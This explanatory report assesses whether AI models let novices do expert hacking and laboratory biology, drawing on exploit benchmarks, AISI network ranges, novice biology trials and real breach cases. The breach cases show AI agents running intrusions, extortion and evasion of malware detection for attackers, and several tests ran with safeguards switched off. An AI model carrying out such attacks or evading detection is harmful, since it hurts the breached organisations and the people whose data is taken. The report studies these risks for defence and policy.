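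Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is some evidence that novices can carry out expert hacking tasks, but it is weak, because Carlini and colleagues report it as an anecdote and don't say how many engineers tried and failed. The engineers were also professional programmers at the company that built the model, so although they were new to security, they were close to experts in directing AI.

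One test measured how often AI models could write working exploits for 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Each model had five attempts at each vulnerability, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 attempts (72%) and partly succeeded in another 29. Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved RAND's challenges a short time before, produced a working exploit in two attempts.

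Another of Anthropic's tests runs models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a five-level scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program's behaviour, on ten targets that had all the latest security fixes. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and attributes the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

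Searching for new flaws still costs money. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, in a run that cost less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full search of about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings, cost just under $20,000. A novice with the same tools would need money and some patience more than knowledge of operating systems.

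An attacker seldom needs a new flaw, because most attacks use known ones that the target hasn't fixed yet. A skilled person can study a security fix and work backwards to an exploit for the old version, but this used to take weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview fixes for Firefox and for the core of Microsoft Windows, all released after the model's training data ended. The model produced its first demonstration for Windows in 31 minutes. It made 8 distinct exploits from 21 Windows flaws, the slowest in 5.7 hours, at roughly $2,000 each, and another 8 from 18 Firefox fixes. Attackers without the skill to write an exploit used to have to wait for a skilled programmer to release one, and that delay protected anyone who installed updates reasonably promptly.

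### The case against the headline figures

Critics accept that Mythos Preview is a large advance but dispute how well its test results apply to real attacks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every one of the 250 Firefox trials began from a crash that someone had already found. The test, which Anthropic designed and ran itself, also removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, along with other protections. An exploit that works under those conditions would usually fail against an ordinary copy of Firefox, where an attacker would need further flaws to get through. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has also written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox, but a single case doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

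This objection does not undermine the increase from two successes to 181, since both models faced the same conditions, but the 72% figure does not apply to attacks on real users.

A second criticism concerns false alarms. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie note that Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that has already been repaired. Schneier and Lie argue that if a model produces thousands of false alarms, its user still needs the skill to sort them from real flaws.

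According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects by late May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. The software security company Echo, which compiled the figures, warns that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If the firms reviewed the best candidates first, a much smaller share of the remaining 21,119 could be real.

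False alarms burden defenders more than attackers. A software maintainer has to read every report, so false ones waste time. An attacker can ignore the reports and try the exploits to see which ones work. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, which were most of those Anthropic looked for, an automatic tool can confirm the fault with almost no errors. A novice can therefore avoid much of the sorting that Schneier and Lie have in mind, at least where a practice copy of the target is available. Flaws in a program's logic are harder to confirm.

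The model seems weaker at judging how severe a flaw is. Anthropic had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws that had since received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found that independent scorers or the software's maintainers disagreed with the model's rating on 14, nearly always because it was too high. The model had rated eight of the flaws critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password, which the model could not determine from the source code. An expert would ask about that early on, while a novice who trusted the rating might spend days on a flaw that proves useless, so subject expertise still saves effort here.

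Schneier and Lie also expect, without offering measurements, that Mythos Preview will do best on programs like those in its training data, such as web browsers and popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. If they are right, AI helps novices most against common software, which also has the most people working to repair it. Experts would keep an advantage in the obscure systems where an attack could do physical damage.

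Results on unfamiliar flaws vary widely. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* covers tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which nearly every model found a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This suggests that success on planted flaws can be a poor guide to success on real ones. However, one flaw is a small sample, and Anthropic's approach of running a thousand agents gives a model many more chances.

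Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports partial success in tests on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts on the easy challenges, up from 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Some work can therefore still be done only by the best human hackers, though novices would not have attempted it anyway.

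### Longer tasks and harder networks

AISI has tracked the same progress over time with a single measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to do it, and experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks in AISI's main set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Because there were so few long tasks and the model never failed them, AISI could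 no longer measure its limit.

These measurements have weaknesses that could bias the results in either direction. The tasks are self-contained and leave out much of a real attack, and few experts were timed on the longest ones. AISI also limited models to processing 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, which may understate what the models can do. In separate work with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely helped because models got stuck. A novice who can't steer a struggling agent can now often pay for it to keep trying.

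To test models on attacks that need many steps, AISI builds *ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to work through on its own. Its earlier ranges were small and undefended. The designers had left a weak route open, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route.

| Model | Range | Planted route | Runs solved |
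|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their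 own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The instructions a model needs are the most direct evidence of whether its user needs security training. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint project with Wiz Research, found that agents running 2025 models were highly proficient when researchers directed them towards a particular task, but less so when given a more realistic, open-ended one. An expert could therefore still help by pointing the agent to the right place. A year later, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that models given only a high-level goal found the right place on Zero Energy themselves, then devised and carried out a new attack from start to finish.

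The test differed from a real break-in at a company. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this meant fewer ways in as well as less to search. The result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once somebody started looking.

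AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A member of the public who gave the released GPT-6.2 Astra the same goal would face refusals and monitoring, so the test shows how little knowledge the model needs from its user, but not what it will do for any user who asks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, still responded the same day. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that a week earlier the agency had described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new kinds of weakness.

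Safeguards that a company puts on its own service do not apply to *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models trailed frontier models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) goes further, claiming that they are already "just as good as the frontier models". The best open-weight model at the time of AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges. So by the summer of 2026, a novice could probably repeat RAND's retest without the cooperation of an American AI company, provided they had a suitable computer or a hosting service and could set the model up.

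Models have since become better at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with one Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than AISI's early ones, and neither could complete the hardest of the three.

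## Do AI models let novices do expert work in biology?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) points out that nobody knew whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Two studies have since tested novices on biology tasks using models from that year. On computer-based tasks, novices did far better with AI than without it, and sometimes better than experts. In a real laboratory, about as many novices finished the work using only the internet as did with AI.

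### Biology on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers recruited two small groups. The first was ten people with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, who answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The second was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and each typically did one long coding task.

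Novices with AI could consult several chatbots at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The eight task sets covered subjects such as laboratory troubleshooting, work with human pathogens and control of simulated equipment. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets.

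The study's results imply that a typical novice would get about 5 out of 100 questions right with the internet and 18 with AI, which is 3.6 times as many. The study's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%.

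The error is small here because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are low. It gets much larger when people already do fairly well without AI.

| Right answers without AI | With an odds ratio of 4.16 | Extra right answers per 100 | Ratio of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 13 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 31 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 | 1.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to novices with AI answering between 12% and 27% of questions correctly. Even at the top of that range, they would get nearly three-quarters wrong. But the marking was strict. On three of the sets, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and an almost complete answer counted as wrong.

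Experts found these questions hard too, and novices with AI outscored them on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the virology troubleshooting set, experts scored 22.2%, novices with AI 27.7% and novices without it 5.1%. On the set about human pathogens, experts scored 31.0%, novices with AI 41.3% and novices without it 10.4%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

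The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices with AI had up to 90 on these sets. The extra time probably explains some of those novices' lead, but it can't explain most of it, because novices without AI had the same 90 minutes and did far worse than the experts.

AI helped on every set except the longest, a virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, which removed the literature search that AI might have shortened. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

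It is unclear how far the results apply to other people. Ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, and some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts. Those participants were novices in biology but were probably better than most beginners at directing a model.

### Models that did better alone

On most question sets, a model working alone scored highest. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices using them. On a set about practical research skills, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Many participants would have scored higher by giving the question to a good model and copying its answer.

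The models could do more than novices got out of them, which is a failure of elicitation. Part of it was unavoidable, because a novice can't know in advance which model will be best at a given kind of question. The novices' own checking may also have contributed, since someone without the expertise to choose between two answers will sometimes discard the right one. Among novices with AI, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

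Deferring to the model works better in an exam than in a laboratory. The exam question already contains the facts the model needs, and a wrong answer loses one mark, whereas an experimenter who follows bad advice may lose a week's work. The participants were also poor judges of when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% and those without it scored about 35%.

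The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the back-and-forth between person and model. The evidence is weak because the set had only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and a few participants had found the questions posted online.

The models' safeguards seem to have been little obstacle. Of the novices with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But that figure comes from what people wrote about their work, so it may include some who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Refusals were common in the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

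### Eight weeks at the bench

From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI helps novices with physical lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants each had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so many had studied biology but were new to lab work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI.

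Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers stated each task only as a high-level objective. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed, and the stock list included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without the safety filters that screen requests for ordinary users.

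The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI appeared to help most with cell culture, keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, on a test that looked only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

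After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. AI may therefore have made success less likely, but the estimated probability that it helped was 85.5%.

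The researchers also divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. These 22 comparisons are not independent evidence, because anyone who gets far into a task also counts towards the total at every earlier step. When the researchers accounted for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Novices who got further with AI could eventually finish a task if they had more than eight weeks.

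### What nine successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and professional forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%. With a true completion rate near 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. With two more successes, the AI group would have had a higher completion rate than the group without AI.

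The trial still provides evidence about large effects. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as it did the odds of a right answer in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, or 17 people instead of four. That would be 3.4 times the rate in the internet group. The upper limit of the trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 2.62, so the models almost certainly helped less with lab work than with answering questions. The trial can't exclude the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' estimate, under which about 12 people in the AI group would have finished.

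### Hands and questions

The usual explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Examples include handling cells without contaminating them and recognising by eye when something is wrong with them. A chatbot can describe these skills, but a novice may need to watch someone use them. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

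In the SecureBio article *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and cite the thousands of high-school students who compete in biological engineering each year.

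Those students usually have teachers, so they are a poor guide to how a novice would do alone. The Active Site trial better supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. But very few participants completed all the core tasks, so basic skill was not enough to finish the whole sequence in the time available.

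Novices in a laboratory also have to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical language and including the relevant details. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study started from questions like these. In a laboratory, a novice must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. The result of a mistake may take days to appear, whereas a hacking agent usually gets an error message within seconds.

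Active Site's participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture for analysis. They probably missed out on useful help, since in mid-2025 models overtook experts for the first time on AISI's tests of troubleshooting from photographs, which used problems that a novice would face. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

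AISI's own studies are more favourable to the models. Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's report doesn't give the success rates, so readers can't calculate how many more plans were feasible. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean an increase from 10% to 34%, or from 40% to 76%.

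AISI scored the plans on a ten-point scale and checked the scale by having laboratory staff carry out some AI-written plans. The novices did not have to make their own plans work. AISI reports separately that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures or comparison group, so the finding shows that novices can succeed with a model but not how much the model helped. Novices may also have interacted with the model more because they were making progress, since people whose experiment is still going have more to ask about.

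### Wrong answers from the models

Poor manual skills and poor questions don't explain all the failures in the Active Site trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. This choice required no manual skill.

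In the AI group, 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded at the hands-on part, about twice the 21% calculated from the original analysis. That analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, which made lack of laboratory skill seem like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose experiment could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded.

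The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Some of the other 31 would have failed there even with a perfect plan. Still, the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice about which pieces to choose, and Hong and colleagues also noticed models suggesting wrong sequences and materials. Similarly, when AISI tested models by themselves, the models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

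A trained biologist might have caught these mistakes before using the materials, but a novice had little chance of doing so and would often have learned of them only after the experiment failed. The programmers in Zhang and colleagues' study did much better on a different task involving DNA fragments, scoring 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. They had a fully written problem to give the model, while Active Site's participants had to gather the information they needed themselves.

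Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that missing hand skills were not the only obstacle and that better advice could make a considerable difference. Just over half of the people who requested materials were not following a workable plan in their last attempt.

### Models of 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the older models did. Both changes should help novices more than experts, who can spot a wrong answer and phrase a precise question. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many older benchmark tasks no longer measure progress. Recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks.

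Models remain weaker at the judgement that Jia and colleagues place at the hard end of their range. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, each ending at a decision point, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best performers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

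The low scores partly reflect how the start-up Gamow Labs built the test. It reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, and it graded the agents against one laboratory's decisions, although other choices might also have been reasonable. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint and a novice usually couldn't, so subject expertise still helps people draw on a model's knowledge.

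Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. The model operates the laboratory itself, as it operates the tools in hacking, but people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when some of the equipment failed. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work.

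Active Site has planned a second study of novices for 2026, which would test newer models more directly. According to MATS's research fellowship listing, *Active Site*, the organisation expects to have chat logs, weekly notebook entries and results for each task. Researchers could use these records to check whether better advice has led to more finished experiments, or whether novices now have sound plans but fail at the lab work.

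## What do real attacks show about how much skill attackers need?

When RAND gave its hacking exercises to an agent, researchers typed the instructions and nobody defended the targets. Records of real attacks show what other people accomplish with agents against real systems. Investigators have recovered complete logs from a few attackers, so we can see which parts of the work the person did.

### One attacker's logs

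The best-documented case became public in June 2026. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker used Claude Code and, less often, OpenAI's agent Codex. He had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and ran the agents from it to attack others, so their logs were stored there. The owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory contained his prompts, the models' reasoning, the tools they had built for him and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

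According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he preferred vague and often extremely short instructions such as "recon this", which told Claude to find out what a target had exposed to the internet. Claude researched the exposed services, picked out likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits for them, checked that it had got in, and collected data and passwords. After each success, it wrote a report explaining how it had gained access and estimating what the data was worth. The models he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation behind the best of the time. They refused only ten times.

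In February 2026 the attacker got into a server where a software developer was running Claude Code, and two weeks later he copied the whole installation to a machine he controlled. Archives of other stolen installations suggest that he did this routinely. Sperisen and colleagues had named installation as the remaining barrier for some non-technical people, and he avoided this barrier by stealing a working installation. But someone with no computing background would struggle to move an installation from one server to another, so he was probably not a complete beginner.

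He was bad at staying hidden. Besides leaving his logs on a stranger's server, he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

He also seems to have been bad at making money. Claude ranked the companies by the ransom they might pay, in a report titled "Goldmine", and he eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling the data. The logs don't show that he earned anything, though he could have sold data without telling an agent. But selling data requires a buyer who trusts the seller and a way to collect payment without getting caught, and an agent that finds software flaws doesn't provide either.

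Claude often found the flaw and wrote the exploit with almost nothing from the attacker to go on, so those break-ins didn't depend on his knowledge of hacking. This is stronger evidence than his short instructions or his blunders. An expert with a good agent might also type "recon this" to save time, and the blunders concerned staying hidden, not breaking in. The logs are less informative about how reliably the method works. Dividing the 14 breaches by the 1,000 sessions wouldn't give a success rate, because he used some sessions to build tools or edit his CV.

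### Easy targets in large numbers

In February 2026, Amazon described similarly limited attackers who had breached 600 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Its security chief, CJ Moses, says in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that their advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". Amazon did not see them exploit software flaws in the firewalls, and advised owners to block access to the management pages from the internet. When the attackers met stronger defences, they moved on to another target. Carrier Management (2026) adds that once inside a network, they "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward automated routes.

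An attacker who can only break into easy targets can still do a lot of damage by trying many companies. Suppose one company in fifty is an easy target. Someone who tries 30 companies by hand has a 45% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). If he has AI agents try 1,000 companies, he can expect to get into about 20, although he is no more skilled. His chance against any particular company is still 2%, so skill matters much more to a spy who needs documents from one ministry than to a thief who will take any company's customer records.

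How many targets are easy to attack depends on the model. The firewall campaign predates the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy range, where nobody had planted a way in. An unskilled attacker with unrestricted access to one of those models would probably not have had to move on to other targets so often.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic monitors the use of Claude and publishes reports on attackers it has caught. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion scheme that, according to Carrier Management, affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic said Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways staff use to connect to company networks remotely, and found vulnerable ones with high success rates. Claude Code could also keep track of stolen passwords and adapt the extortion to what the stolen data contained.

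In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That figure describes how much labour the spies saved, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they needed. The remaining 10 to 20% could include the decisions that took the most experience, and a state-sponsored group would have people with the experience to make them.

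Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned, and the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The rise could mean malicious users were doing more dangerous things, or that Anthropic had become better at catching the dangerous ones. The rise doesn't show whether those users were less skilled than before, because an expert who uses Claude to attack a bank would also be rated high risk.

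Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, makes a much bolder claim, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals, so investigators can no longer tell from the quality of an attack who is behind it.

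Most of the cases in the same report involve people with training or a fairly long criminal record. One is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operation's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. These attackers were already sophisticated, and the agents saved them time.

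Anthropic illustrates the claim with suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts followed by extortion. The example partly fits, because the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and gave Claude general goals, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. One of them exposed his server's address and several of his access tokens, as the attacker in the OALABS case may also have done. But he also ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left inside. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic counts these affiliates among "advanced threat actors".

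A Chinese-speaking espionage group in Hunan comes closer to supporting the claim, since two of its operators were undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and kept AI agents searching for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A few years earlier, students would hardly have managed this alongside their studies. However, the two were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. RAND would probably have placed them among its technical participants rather than its novices.

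The best support for the claim is the case of a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who worked alone in the spring of 2026. He targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. With Claude, he developed an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and tested it in a practice environment first. He then built a search engine of people affiliated with the movement he opposed and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but doesn't say what he could do without AI. He may have tested the exploit first because he was an experienced programmer, or because Claude suggested it.

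These cases support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can now do what used to take a team. Anthropic makes the same claim, with two caveats that count against the bolder one. People still chose the targets, decided how to profit and reviewed the results, and a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises.

The cases may understate what an unskilled attacker could do, because none of the hacking operations used Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The company found no malicious hacking on those models.

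### Artex and Cairn

The attackers in these cases mostly used general-purpose agents or harnesses they had built or adapted. By autumn 2026, many attackers were using ready-made attack harnesses, which are free programs that use a model to try to break into systems. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes the two best known, Artex and Cairn. The user enters a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. Agents then plan the attack, look for vulnerabilities and try to get in with standard hacking tools. They share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so they can run day and night without constant supervision.

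The developer of such a harness has already decided how to divide up an attack and which tools the model needs. Artex doesn't include a model, so users connect their own, which can be Claude, GPT or one of several open-weight models. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined.

Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) names Artex's developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. He released the tool in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. After reports of abuse, he denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and on 8 October he removed it from GitHub, a site for sharing code. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026)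 reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so there are fewer attackers than panels. The count is also by internet address, so a panel that moved to a new address may appear twice.

The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The bureau says the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. In one of two campaigns the alert mentions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they compromised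 a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

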